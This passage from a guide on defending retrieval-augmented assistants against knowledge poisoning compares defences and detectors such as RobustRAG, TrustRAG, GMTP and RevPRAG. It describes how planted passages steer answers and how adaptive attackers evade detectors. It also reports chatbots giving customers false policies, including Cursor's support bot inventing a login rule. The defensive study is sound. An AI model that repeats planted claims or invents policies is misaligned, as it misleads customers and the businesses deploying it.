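These limits make a guarantee possible. The attacker may know everything about the system, including the question, and may put any text at any rank in the search results, but can plant only a fixed number of passages. For each test question, the researchers work out every answer the system could then give. If all of them are right, the question counts as certified, and *certified accuracy* is the share of questions that pass. These are the results with one planted passage among ten, across two models and the different ways of combining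 answers:

| Questions | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 53–62% | 26–36% |

A certified accuracy of 36% is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Some of the other 64% of answers were wrong to begin with, and for the rest the researchers can't rule out a successful attack. Against PoisonedRAG and an instruction-based attack on Natural Questions, RobustRAG still got 51% to 65% of the answers right, and neither attack succeeded more than 12% of the time.

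In most of Xiang and colleagues' question-answering tests, clean accuracy hardly changed. The largest loss was 7 percentage points, and putting three passages in each prompt removed it but weakened the guarantee. The losses are larger when an answer needs facts from several passages. Suppose a customer asks whether she can return sale shoes she bought 25 days ago. If one passage gives the 30-day return period and another excludes sale items, no single-passage prompt contains the whole answer.

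The keyword version with ten passages makes eleven model calls, ten for the separate answers and one for the final reply. Xiang and colleagues found that RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an undefended system, while Zhou and colleagues found that it took 11 to 12 times as long. Each call is short and the calls can run at the same time, so the delay depends heavily on the set-up.

### How many votes the true answer needs

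A simple vote shows the limit of this protection. Suppose the assistant retrieves ten passages. Eight say the refund period is 30 days, and two don't mention it. An attacker then replaces some of the eight with passages that say 90 days.

| Passages replaced | Votes for 30 days | Votes for 90 days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 30 days |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 30 days |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Tie |

If *s* passages support the true answer and the attacker replaces *r* of them, the true answer wins only when s − r > r, or r < s/2. Passages that give no answer don't help. If only two of the ten state the policy, replacing one gives a tie. If only one does, replacing it leaves only the false answer.

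Voting is therefore weakest for facts that the knowledge base states only once, which often include company policies. A well-organised company puts each rule on one page and links to it from everywhere else, so that nobody has to update several copies. For the jacket question, the retailer's returns policy counts as one vote for 30 days, the ticket counts as one vote for 90 days, and the article on exchanges doesn't count for either.

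RobustRAG's keyword version wouldn't settle that tie. By default, it keeps a keyword that appears in at least min(0.2 × n, 3) answers, where *n* is the number of answers other than "I don't know". With two such answers, the threshold is 0.4, so "30 days" and "90 days" are both kept with one appearance each. The model then has to choose between the two figures with no indication that one came from the policy page.

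Xiang and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that even a person couldn't answer reliably from the passages alone if planted passages were at least as numerous as the useful genuine ones. That is true if the person sees only the text. An employee at the retailer could answer easily because she would also see that one document is the official policy and the other is a customer's ticket.

The retailer could use that information to give sources different weights. If a reviewed page had five votes and a ticket had one, four planted tickets would lose by one vote and a fifth would force a tie. Counting all of a customer's tickets as one vote would stop a single account from winning by repetition. These weights require a reliable trust level for each passage. But if the retailer has reliable trust levels, it can answer refund questions from reviewed pages alone, and planted tickets would not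 affect the answer, however many there were.

Plain voting suits the suede question better. If eight of ten forum posts recommend the same brush and one planted post recommends bleach, the bleach is easily outvoted. One planted post couldn't change the popular advice, though that advice could still be wrong.

### The same attack against four defences

Quan and colleagues ran PoisonedRAG against several defences under the same conditions, with one planted passage among ten. Their comparison includes InstructRAG, which relies on prompting. It shows the model worked examples of how to judge which retrieved documents are useful before answering. The table gives averages over three small models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B), worked out from the published results:

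| Defence | Natural Questions: clean accuracy | Natural Questions: attack success | HotpotQA: clean accuracy | HotpotQA: attack success | Calls to the main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 39% | 73% | 57% | 1 |
| InstructRAG | 77% | 36% | 74% | 46% | 1 |
| TrustRAG | 75% | 15% | 69% | 20% | 3 |
| RobustRAG | 65% | 12% | 56% | 29% | 11 |
| RAGSentinel | 68% | 4% | 66% | 9% | 1 |

RAGSentinel's developers ran these tests, so its lead deserves some caution, but the table still shows a trade-off between stopping attacks and preserving accuracy. On Natural Questions, RAGSentinel stopped nearly all of the attacks but lowered clean accuracy by about five points, a loss that would affect customers even when there was no attack. TrustRAG kept its accuracy but let through more than three times as many attacks. It could also draw on the models' own knowledge of public facts.

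### Warnings, rewording and visible conflicts

Telling the model to be careful is the easiest measure, but the InstructRAG results suggest that it doesn't achieve much. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, InstructRAG cut PoisonedRAG's success rate with Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions from 73% to 37%. With GPT-4o, it made no difference on Natural Questions, and on HotpotQA the rate rose from 48% to 63%. Quan and colleagues point out that such prompts rely on the model to notice contradictions, which is harder when the planted passage is plausible.

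A warning could be more useful if the prompt also identified who wrote each passage. A model can apply a rule such as "Don't take refund periods from customers' messages" if the messages have reliable labels.

Rewording the question before retrieval is another defense that takes little compute, since it needs only one short model call. A planted passage that copies the expected question word for word should then be a slightly worse match. Zou and colleagues tried this against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, and the attack's success rate fell only from 97% to 87%. A reworded question keeps its meaning, so its embedding stays close to the original's. On nearly all of the question sets in the RSB benchmark, rewording also failed to stop attacks.

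The assistant could also tell the customer that its sources disagree, as Copilot did with the false sales figures. It would be safer to withhold the answer and pass her question to an employee who can open both documents, because she can't tell which refund period is correct and may reasonably rely on the longer one.

This works only if both versions reach the model and the model treats them as conflicting. It wouldn't help with questions about gifts without a receipt, because no official page covers them, and it might not help with a ticket that calls 30 days the old period. Anyone who files enough contradictory tickets could also cause every refund question to go to the support staff, which costs money but doesn't mislead customers.

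### Attackers who know the defence

Many of these results come from attacks that predate the defence. Xiang and colleagues warn that such tests can overstate how well a defence works, because a stronger, untried attack may exist. RobustRAG's guarantee avoids this problem because it covers anything an attacker could write within the limit on planted passages, but its certified accuracy is zero when five of ten passages are planted.

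Kim and colleagues tested RAGDefender on MS-MARCO against attackers who knew how it worked and planted two passages for every genuine one. The attackers made their passages less alike, replaced words with synonyms or varied the sentence structure, and succeeded between 5% and 15% of the time. That is a good result against groups of planted passages, but it is weak evidence of how RAGDefender would handle a lone ticket, which has no near-copies for it to find. Kim and colleagues leave stronger informed attacks to future work.

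Quan and colleagues designed three attacks on RAGSentinel, each aimed at a different part of the method. On HotpotQA, these raised the attack success rate from 8% to as much as 11%. The attackers knew the whole procedure but had no access to the second model that reads the passages. By default this is BGE-M3, which anyone can download, so a real attacker might guess it. Quan and colleagues say that defending against an attacker who can query the second model directly is still an open problem.

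The evidence for TrustRAG is more limited. Zhou and colleagues varied the style and reasoning of the planted passages and, in a separate test, left out the copied question. The attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time with a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. These tests mainly challenge the clustering stage and don't show what happens when an attacker targets the comparison with the model's own knowledge.

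GRADA's main experiments include no attacker who adapts to it. In two of the four attacks that Zheng and colleagues used, the attacker has access to the retriever, but that is different from knowing how GRADA will rank the results. The InstructRAG figures and the 87% result for rewording also come from attacks that weren't designed to beat those defenses.

The retailer can find out how much a vote would guarantee without writing any attack text. Using a private copy of the index with nothing planted in it, the testers have the model answer each of the 200 refund questions from the marker test nine times, each time from a different one of the top nine passages. The right answer is sure to survive one planted passage among ten only if it leads the next most common answer by at least two votes. For the jacket question, only the returns policy gives the refund period, so the right answer leads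 by one vote at most and isn't guaranteed to survive.

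## Finding and removing planted documents

Suppose three tickets in the retailer's index contain the sentence "I have 90 days to get a refund." An attacker wrote the first, a customer who had mixed up two shops wrote the second, and the third dates from the Christmas promotion, when the sentence was true. A program that reads only that sentence can't tell which ticket was planted.

The retailer may still want to search its index for planted documents, because ingestion controls don't affect the 149,000 ticket passages indexed before the controls were introduced.

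### Two simple scans that failed

One way to look for suspicious text is to measure its *perplexity*, how unexpected the words are to a language model. For a text of *n* words,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | the words before wᵢ) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word. If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Gibberish scores much higher than ordinary prose.

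Zou and colleagues compared the perplexity of PoisonedRAG's planted texts with that of the genuine texts in the knowledge base. Any threshold that caught most of the planted texts also flagged a large share of the genuine ones. GPT-4 had written the false claims, so they read well, and each claim followed an ordinary question. Even the texts optimised for the retriever were only slightly easier to detect.

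Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind RAGDefender, had more success with perplexity in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*. Their perplexity filter removed at least 99.6% of the PoisonedRAG texts optimised for the retriever, but only 21% to 62% of the texts from an attack that uses a language model to keep its wording natural. Their results for optimised text are hard to reconcile with those of Zou and colleagues, who name cl100k_base as the model behind their scores. But cl100k_base is a tokeniser, which cuts text into pieces and has no word probabilities. Zou and colleagues' exact method is therefore unclear, which may explain part of the difference.

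Both teams' results suggest that perplexity is a poor test for planted text that is fluent. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that planted text from a language model is often more fluent than genuine web pages. In a customer support system, a perplexity filter might mostly remove badly typed messages from honest customers.

Removing duplicates was even less effective. Zou and colleagues computed a SHA-256 hash of every text and deleted any text whose hash matched another's. The attack success rate stayed the same on all three question sets because GPT-4 had worded each planted text differently, so no two hashes matched. Software that looks for near-copies would catch more planted texts, but it would miss a lone planted ticket. It could also flag tickets from honest customers, who often describe the same problem in very similar words.

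### Five planted passages among 200,000

Even a good detector runs into trouble when planted passages are rare. Suppose 5 of the retailer's 200,000 passages are planted, and a detector catches 90% of planted passages and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. On average it finds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 planted passages and raises 0.01 × 199,995 ≈ 2,000 false alarms. Its *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, is

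4.5 / (4.5 + 2,000) ≈ 0.2%

or about one alarm in 445. At two minutes each, checking them all would take 67 hours, and a reviewer who has just read several hundred honest tickets in a row may well skim past the planted one.

For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine passage in 44,000. Catching more of the planted passages would hardly help, because precision would still be about 0.2% even if the detector found all five.

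The same detector is more practical for new text. If the retailer closes 300 tickets a day, the detector would raise about three false alarms daily, and checking them would take six minutes. Nearly all the alarms would still be false, but someone could read every one.

### What newer detectors measure

Most newer detectors avoid scanning the whole index. They check only the passages retrieved for a question, or the answer that the model gives.

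**Words that are hard to predict.** Kim and colleagues' method, GMTP, looks for words that someone inserted to raise a passage's similarity score. It first finds up to ten words (strictly, tokens) that contribute most to the score, using the score's gradients, which show how much a small change to each word would alter it. It then hides each of these words in turn and uses BERT, a small language model, to predict it from the rest of the text. GMTP averages the probabilities BERT gave the five hardest words to predict, and discards the passage if that average is below a tenth of the average for known relevant passages.

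In tests with the DPR retriever, the average probability was at most 0.06% for planted passages and at least 14% for relevant ones. GMTP removed at least 99.9% of planted passages from three attacks, and PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 80% to 3.5%. GMTP also made retrieval worse on some data. When there was no attack, a standard measure of ranking quality fell by a quarter to a third on MS-MARCO.

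All these planted texts were optimised for retrieval. Kim and colleagues say that GMTP may not work well on naturally written false information, which they didn't test. They add, correctly, that an attacker can't be sure such text will be retrieved, but the retailer's attacker doesn't need to be. In a ticket about returning a jacket, the words that match the customer's question are "return", "jacket" and "refund", and BERT would easily predict them.

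**The model's internal state.** *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) checks answers instead of documents. It records the answering model's activations, the numbers inside its layers, just before that model begins to write. A second, smaller network compares these activations with those from labelled examples of correct and poisoned answers, and gives the new answer the label of the nearest example.

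Across three question sets and five models, RevPRAG caught 97% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7% of correct ones. With another retriever, it wrongly flagged up to 7.5%. When only one of the five retrieved passages was planted, it caught 97% to 99% of poisoned answers on HotpotQA and wrongly flagged 2% to 5% of correct ones.

Checking answers makes the base rate much less of a problem, because one planted ticket can affect many answers. In the marker test, a single ticket changed 4.5% of refund answers. If 1,000 customers ask about refunds, 45 would get the false period. A detector that catches 98% of those answers and wrongly flags 1% of the other 955 raises 44 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, a precision of 82%. With 7.5% false alarms, precision would fall to 38%. (If nobody has planted anything, every alarm is false.)

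RevPRAG needs access to the model's activations, so a retailer that rents a model through an ordinary interface can't use it, though the model's provider could. Tan and colleagues tested it on small, old models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 2 13B, and on public facts. It could partly be detecting a clash between the passage and what the model already knows, and there might be no such clash over one shop's refund period. They also didn't test whether honest mistakes look different from planted ones.

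**Words shared with the question and answer.** Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use a property that they call frequency density. A small language model first answers the question from one passage alone. The software then computes

frequency density = occurrences in the passage of words that match the question or that answer ÷ number of different words in the passage

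Planted passages tend to score higher because they repeat the question and support one answer. The simpler version of the method, FilterRAG, removes passages that score 0.2 or more. ML-FilterRAG combines this measure with three others in a trained classifier.

With GPT-4o as the answering model, FilterRAG cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 83–93% to 3–9%, depending on the question set. The same false answers appeared in 2–9% of responses even with no planted text, so little of the attack's effect remained. Accuracy was 3 to 9 percentage points lower with FilterRAG than in an unpoisoned system, and 1 to 4 points lower with ML-FilterRAG. Neither method needs access to the answering model's internals.

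On MS-MARCO with GPT-4, lowering the threshold to 0.1 cut accuracy from 84% to 62%, while raising it to 0.5 let through so many planted texts that they made up 77% of the texts passed to the model. Edemacu and colleagues tested only PoisonedRAG, with two planted passages among four candidates, so they didn't test a single planted ticket.

A well-written help page could also fail this check. For example, the entry "How long do I have to return a jacket? You have 30 days." has 12 different words, and words from the question or the answer occur 12 times, so its density is 1.0, five times the threshold. A longer entry would score lower, but putting the customer's question at the top of the official page still makes the page look more like a planted text, even though it helps the page rank well.

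TRIS first uses a different embedding model to sort the retrieved passages into three groups and keeps the largest. It then discards passages whose first 20 tokens nearly repeat the question. In an optional third check, a language model answers the question from its own knowledge, and TRIS removes passages that strongly contradict that answer unless they show signs of a genuine update.

With five planted passages per question and 50 retrieved, TRIS cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. Most of the improvement came from the check for repeated questions, which alone cut the Natural Questions rate to 4%. When the attacker reworded the question, that check caught almost nothing and the rate was 32%. The third check lowered the rate to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

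Like TrustRAG's comparison stage, the third check depends on what the model learned in training. Bin Munir and colleagues tested it with ten questions about events after the model's training, and it gave no judgement on any of them, so it would probably not catch a planted document that misstates a private refund period. TRIS also needs a fairly large set of passages to sort. When only five were retrieved, the attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time.

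| Detector | Access it needs | Planted passages in the main tests | Test with one planted passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMTP | The retriever's gradients | Five per question or trigger word, optimised for retrieval | None |
| RevPRAG | The answering model's activations | Five per question | Yes, with one among five |
| FilterRAG | The retrieved passages and a small language model | Two among four | None |
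| TRIS | The retrieved passages and a second embedding model | Five per question | Uninformative, since the attack also failed without TRIS |

RevPRAG has the best evidence for detecting a single planted passage, but many operators can't use it. None of the four teams tested an ordinary false claim about a company's private policy.

### Signals outside the text

Xu and colleagues suggest looking at a passage's provenance, its behaviour across many questions, and how much it influences the answers. An operator can already monitor some of these with ordinary logs, although the methods below haven't been tested in the way the four detectors have.

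#### New passages that appear in many answers

The software should log the identifier of every passage that reaches the model and the date the passage entered the index. Each morning it can list the passages less than a month old that appeared in the most prompts. In the marker test, the ticket was retrieved for 6% of refund questions. If 100 customers a day ask about refunds, a ticket like that would appear in about six prompts a day, while most tickets would appear in none.

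Reading the top ten documents each day takes an employee about 20 minutes, however large the index is. Some of these documents will be there for good reasons. For example, if a new shoe has a faulty buckle, the first ticket about it will suddenly be useful to many customers. Text aimed at a rare question will never reach the top of the list, because other questions seldom retrieve it. Zou and colleagues tried 1,000 questions that PoisonedRAG's texts weren't written for, and only 0.3% of them retrieved any of those texts.

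#### Passages and answers that contradict a reviewed page

The retailer can also use the registry of approved figures, against which it checks new text, to search the existing index. Suppose 400 ticket passages state a refund period and 60 of them give a period other than 30 days. An employee can read 60 passages in two hours. Perhaps 50 mention the Christmas promotion, nine are customers' mistakes and one is planted. She doesn't have to tell these apart, because none of the 60 should supply an answer about the current refund period.

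The same comparison works on answers. If the assistant is about to tell a customer that she has 90 days but the registry lists 30, the software can detect the mismatch and pass the question to an employee. This works even if nobody knows which passage caused the error. It won't catch an answer like "you can return it whenever you like", or a false claim about something the registry doesn't cover, such as gifts without a receipt.

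#### Policy questions with known answers

The retailer can also ask its assistant a fixed set of policy questions every night and compare the replies with the approved answers. The best time is after the new index is ready but before customers can use it. If a reply changes overnight and the policy hasn't, the new passages in that prompt are suspect, and there can be at most three of them.

The set needs many wordings of each important question. If a planted ticket changes 4.5% of refund answers, as the marker did, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen refund questions reveals it is 1 − 0.955ⁿ:

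| Refund questions asked | Chance that at least one answer is false |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% |
| 20 | 60% |
| 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

Asking the same 20 questions the next night adds little, since they will probably miss any ticket they missed before. The retailer should therefore keep some questions fixed, so that changes are easy to see, and draw the rest from recent conversations. It should also compare the retrieved passages. The marker appeared in the retriever's results for 6% of questions, so 50 questions would have a 95% chance of retrieving a similar ticket at least once.

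Topics without a policy page need their own questions. When asked about gifts without a receipt, for example, the assistant should reply that an employee will help. If it gives a refund period instead, it must have got the figure from somewhere other than a policy page.

### Tracing a false answer

Suppose a customer complains that the assistant promised her 90 days to request a refund. The retailer should stop the assistant from answering refund questions until it has found the cause, but shouldn't delete anything yet.

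First, the retailer should save the evidence: the whole conversation, any reworded versions of the question, the retrieved passages and their scores, the reranker's choices, the final prompt, the model's version and the answer. It should also copy the current index and keep the original ticket with its sender's details. The citation alone isn't enough, as the Slack AI demonstration showed. The retailer will also need the logs to identify who else received the false period when it contacts customers.

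If none of the saved passages mentions 90 days, the figure may have come from a stored answer, the assistant's memory or the model. A shop that promises the wrong refund period has good reason to spend an hour checking the passages by hand. Zou and colleagues consider it impractical to do this after every error, because errors have so many possible causes, and that objection is reasonable for a general search engine.

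If several passages could be responsible, the investigator can run the question again and leave out one passage at a time:

| Passages in the prompt | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ticket, returns policy, article on exchanges | 90 days |
| Returns policy, article on exchanges | 30 days |
| Ticket, article on exchanges | 90 days |
| Ticket, returns policy | 90 days |

The answer changes only without the ticket, so the ticket is responsible. Each combination needs several runs because a model's answers vary.

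This test can miss the cause if two tickets make the same claim. Removing either one leaves the other in the prompt, so the answer stays at 90 days. RAGForensics, the system described in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), works in rounds instead. It retrieves the texts most likely to have caused the false answer, identifies the ones that did, then retrieves again. It stops when no planted text remains among the top results for that question.

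The repetition matters because removing a passage lets the next-ranked one move up. Suppose an attacker has planted five tickets about refunds and the assistant retrieves three passages. The first round can reveal at most three of them. If the investigator removes those three and stops, the other two take their places.

*RAGForensics* starts from a known false answer because checking every text in the knowledge base would take too much computation and wrongly flag too many legitimate texts, which is the base-rate problem again. Starting from the answer leaves the retailer's investigator with perhaps ten passages to check instead of 200,000.

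A second approach, *Who Taught the Lie?* (Xu et al., 2025), gives each passage a responsibility score that combines signals from retrieval and from the response. The evaluation has separate counts for harmless passages that the method flags and planted ones that it misses. For the retailer, flagging the returns policy could lead to the removal of the only correct statement of the refund period, while missing a planted ticket leaves customers with the false one. An employee should therefore read every flagged passage before deleting it.

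Tracing can show which passage caused the answer, but not whether its author meant to deceive anyone. The sender's other tickets may help establish intent, but the repair is the same either way.

### Deleting every copy

By the time somebody complains, a planted claim may exist in several places. In the ConfusedPilot tests, a deleted document stopped affecting Copilot's answers within about a minute, but deleting the original doesn't remove text that other software has already copied or rewritten.

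| Where the claim may survive | How to find it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket's passages in the index | Ticket number in the provenance record | Delete them all, including overlapping neighbours and keyword entries |
| The original ticket | Ticket number | Keep it as evidence, but exclude it from the nightly export |
| Stored answers to common questions | Subject, such as refunds | Clear every stored answer on the subject |
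| Drafted articles, snippets and summaries | The conversations behind each text | Withdraw them and review them again |
| The assistant's memory | Notes saved since the ticket arrived | Delete notes that repeat the claim |
| Later conversations that repeat the claim | The answer logs | Exclude them from the nightly export |
| Backups and test copies | The list of systems that receive a copy | Delete the claim again after any restoration |

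The order matters. If the retailer deletes the passages but forgets to exclude the ticket, that night's export could put them back.

Cleanup can easily miss later conversations. If the retailer saves chats with the assistant as tickets, each chat in which a customer was told "90 days" becomes another document containing the false period. These tickets come from honest customers and give the period in the assistant's own words. They remain after the attacker's ticket is deleted.

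Searching for "90 days" won't find every copy, because the period may be worded as "three months" in a summary. Provenance records are more reliable if each draft and summary lists all the tickets it was based on. Without them, the investigator can use the planted passage as a search query and read its nearest neighbours in the index.

### Repeating the questions and looking for more

Once the copies are gone, the retailer should ask the customer's original question again, then the questions from the marker test, each in a new conversation. Some should go through the public chat window as well, because a test that calls the model directly would miss a stored answer. The investigator should also check that none of the deleted passages' identifiers appears in the retrieval logs for these tests, since the model could answer correctly even with the false claim in its prompt.

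The final step is to look for other planted tickets, including ones about different subjects. *RAGForensics* stops when the results for one question are clean, so it can miss a ticket by the same person about warranties. The retailer should read everything else from that account and from accounts that share its address, order number or payment card. It should also check similarly worded tickets that arrived around the same time, because an attacker may have used unrelated email addresses.

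The detector that was nearly useless on the whole index would work well on these search results. Suppose the search returns 30 tickets, five of them planted. A detector that catches 90% of planted tickets and wrongly flags 1% of the others would, on average, find 4.5 planted tickets and raise 0.25 false alarms, a precision of about 95%. But an employee could read all 30 tickets in an hour without using a detector.

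## When a false policy answer reaches a customer

Deleting the planted ticket doesn't undo the answers the assistant has already given. Some customers still believe they have 90 days, and the retailer has to decide what to do about them.

So far the false answer has favoured the customer, at the retailer's expense. A planted ticket could just as easily give 14 days as the limit. The assistant would then turn away people who have a right to a refund, and many of them would probably accept the answer and shop elsewhere. The retailer would see fewer returns and no complaints. A ticket could also give a fraudster's phone number as the refund line, and the customer might then lose far more than the price of a jacket.

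Employees can make the damage worse. A support agent who asks the assistant before replying gets the same false return period, so the customer also hears "90 days" from a person. The ticket system then records the reply as an employee's, which gives it a higher trust level than a customer's message. Passing a doubtful question to an employee helps only if the employee reads the returns policy instead of relying on the assistant.

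If the assistant can also issue refunds, the money may be gone before anyone has looked at the claim.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known dispute over a chatbot's false policy is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in 2024. By coincidence, it also involved a 90-day refund window. In November 2022, on the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told him that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" linked to a page that said the airline would not consider requests after the trip. Lerners, a Canadian law firm, notes that Moffatt didn't read that page.

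He applied within a week. In February 2023, after months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link, and the airline still didn't pay.

The tribunal treated the claim as *negligent misrepresentation*. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, that he reasonably relied on the statement, and that he lost money as a result. The duty of care arose from the relationship between a company and its customer. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

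Air Canada argued that the correct policy was on another page of its site. This defence failed because the airline couldn't explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the site against another. Its defence based on its contract terms also failed, because it didn't produce them.

Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, the difference between what he paid and what the tribunal thought the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. (All these sums are in Canadian dollars. The decision seems to contain two addition errors of $10 each, both in Air Canada's favour. Its own figures for fares and taxes give damages of $670.88.)

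The tribunal awarded these damages for a loss and did not find that the chatbot had made a binding promise. In the jacket example, the customer's loss therefore depends on when she asked. If she hears "90 days" on day 10 and therefore waits until day 45, she loses a refund she could have had. If she first asks on day 60, the real deadline has already passed, so the false answer costs her little, perhaps only the postage.

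The decision carries little weight as precedent. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Searching CRT Decisions* explains that even the decisions the tribunal flags as noteworthy set no precedent and don't bind its own members. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to fellow legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so a company that could show careful testing might do better.

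### Cursor's imaginary login rule

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that switching between devices logged them out. According to Goldman's *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025), those who contacted support got an email from "Sam" saying that this was expected under a new login policy. Sam was a bot, and there was no such policy. The email called one device per subscription "a core security feature", according to eWeek.

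The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, then wrote on Reddit that the company had no such rule, apologised and said it was looking into a bug that logged people out. The false answer harmed the company without any legal claim, because customers believed it and left.

The Moffatt and Cursor cases are useful because the customer's experience would have been the same if someone had planted the false answer. Neither case involved poisoning. Cursor's bot made up its rule, and although nobody established why Air Canada's chatbot gave the wrong answer, nobody suggested that a stranger had planted it.

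A more recent Canadian dispute ended without going to court. A chatbot at BMW Toronto offered to buy back a customer's car for $27,162.79, but the dealer withdrew the offer. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer* reports that the dealer honoured the offer after the broadcaster CBC contacted it. The dealership now has people handle such transactions, according to Autoblog's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026).

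### Court decisions in 2026

The most detailed ruling on a company's own chatbot comes from the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued a cosmetic-treatment company whose chatbot had told a visitor that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both were doctors, but neither had a specialist qualification, and two of the three titles the chatbot gave them don't exist. On 12 May 2026 the court banned the company from making these claims.

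The company said that its chatbot worked from a vector database of its own web pages and FAQs. Both sides agreed that none of those texts contained the false claim. The court still treated the answers as the company's own misleading commercial conduct, because the company had chosen to use the chatbot and could control how it communicated. The company had shown that control after the association's first letter, when it switched the chatbot off and then added an instruction to the prompt and a filter for the word "Facharzt" (specialist), after which the false answers stopped.

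The company also argued that customers know chatbots make mistakes. The court disagreed, reasoning that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's and that the company was unlikely to have installed a chatbot its customers distrusted.

Fixing the chatbot did not prevent the ban. German law presumes that a company that has committed one violation may commit another. A company can normally remove that presumption only by signing an undertaking not to repeat the violation, with a penalty for breaking it, and this company had refused to sign one. A culpable breach of the ban could now cost it up to €250,000. The ruling may still change. In June, CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed it as not final, with an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice allowed.

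Two weeks later, a regional court in Munich issued an interim injunction against Google because AI Overviews, the AI answers in its search engine, had linked a publishing house to subscription scams (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The court held that the overviews were Google's own content, not mere search results (LG München I, 2026). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that a disclaimer telling users to check the information didn't protect Google, and that the company said it would appeal.

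A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. A chatbot gave a user called Liang false information about a university campus and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The court rejected the promise because an AI cannot make "legally recognized expressions of intent", according to City News Service. The developer would be liable only if Liang could prove fault and concrete damage, according to CADE's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors*. Neither side appealed, and the law firm Gowling WLG describes the judgment as final.

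The Hangzhou decision would do little to help the retailer. Liang asked a developer's chatbot about an institution the developer didn't run, while the retailer's customer is asking the shop about its own terms, for which she has no better source.

*The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reads Hamm and Moffatt together as a sign that courts may be "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for chatbots on their own websites. That reading fits Hamm better than Moffatt, where the tribunal found a lack of reasonable care. The firm had found no similar US decision by June 2026.

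### If a stranger planted the answer

None of these courts had to decide what happens when an outsider deliberately causes the false answer. Their reasoning suggests that the retailer would usually remain responsible to its customer, though it would have more grounds to dispute that responsibility.

The Hamm judgment comes closest to the question. German competition law has a separate, milder rule for businesses whose facilities let other people break the law, such as online marketplaces. These businesses have to take only precautions that are possible and reasonable. The company asked the court to apply this rule, but the court refused because the chatbot was not a third party and the company had committed the violation itself. A retailer could reply that its case did involve a third party, the author of the ticket, but that author wrote only to the retailer, and the retailer's assistant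 told customers they had 90 days.

The court added that the company would have lost under the milder rule too. Customers were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications, the danger of a false answer was obvious, and the fix was easy. Much the same is true of refund periods. A retailer that copies every customer's ticket into its index unread would struggle to call a planted one unforeseeable, especially if it had run the marker test, seen 4.5% of refund answers go wrong and changed nothing. If an attacker had instead broken into a well-protected server and altered the returns policy, the argument would be much stronger. (The court's standard was also particularly strict because the case concerned health.)

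Under the reasoning in Moffatt, a planted ticket would be relevant to only one of the five requirements, whether the company had been negligent. The statement would be just as false and the customer's reliance just as reasonable. But if the person who planted the ticket then asks for a refund on day 80, she can't claim to have relied on an answer she knew was false. This is another reason to keep the original ticket and its sender's details.

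The Munich court's reasoning might change slightly for an answer that faithfully repeats a planted ticket. PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives three grounds from the written judgment: the overviews use their own wording, they contain claims found in no source, and treating them as search results would leave victims without a remedy. The second ground would not apply, because the ticket is a source, but the other two would remain.

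DLA Piper explains that California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A defendant could therefore use a planted ticket as evidence that somebody else shares the blame.

The customer can still bring a claim against the retailer if a supplier built the assistant. The Hamm court held the company responsible for the contractor that had built its chatbot. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons expect courts to place the risk on the business that uses the technology, at least at first and particularly when the claim comes from a consumer, but they expect harder disputes between companies in a supply chain. The retailer should therefore check whether and how its supplier contract covers planted content before it needs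 to rely on that contract.

### Which rules apply to a refund assistant

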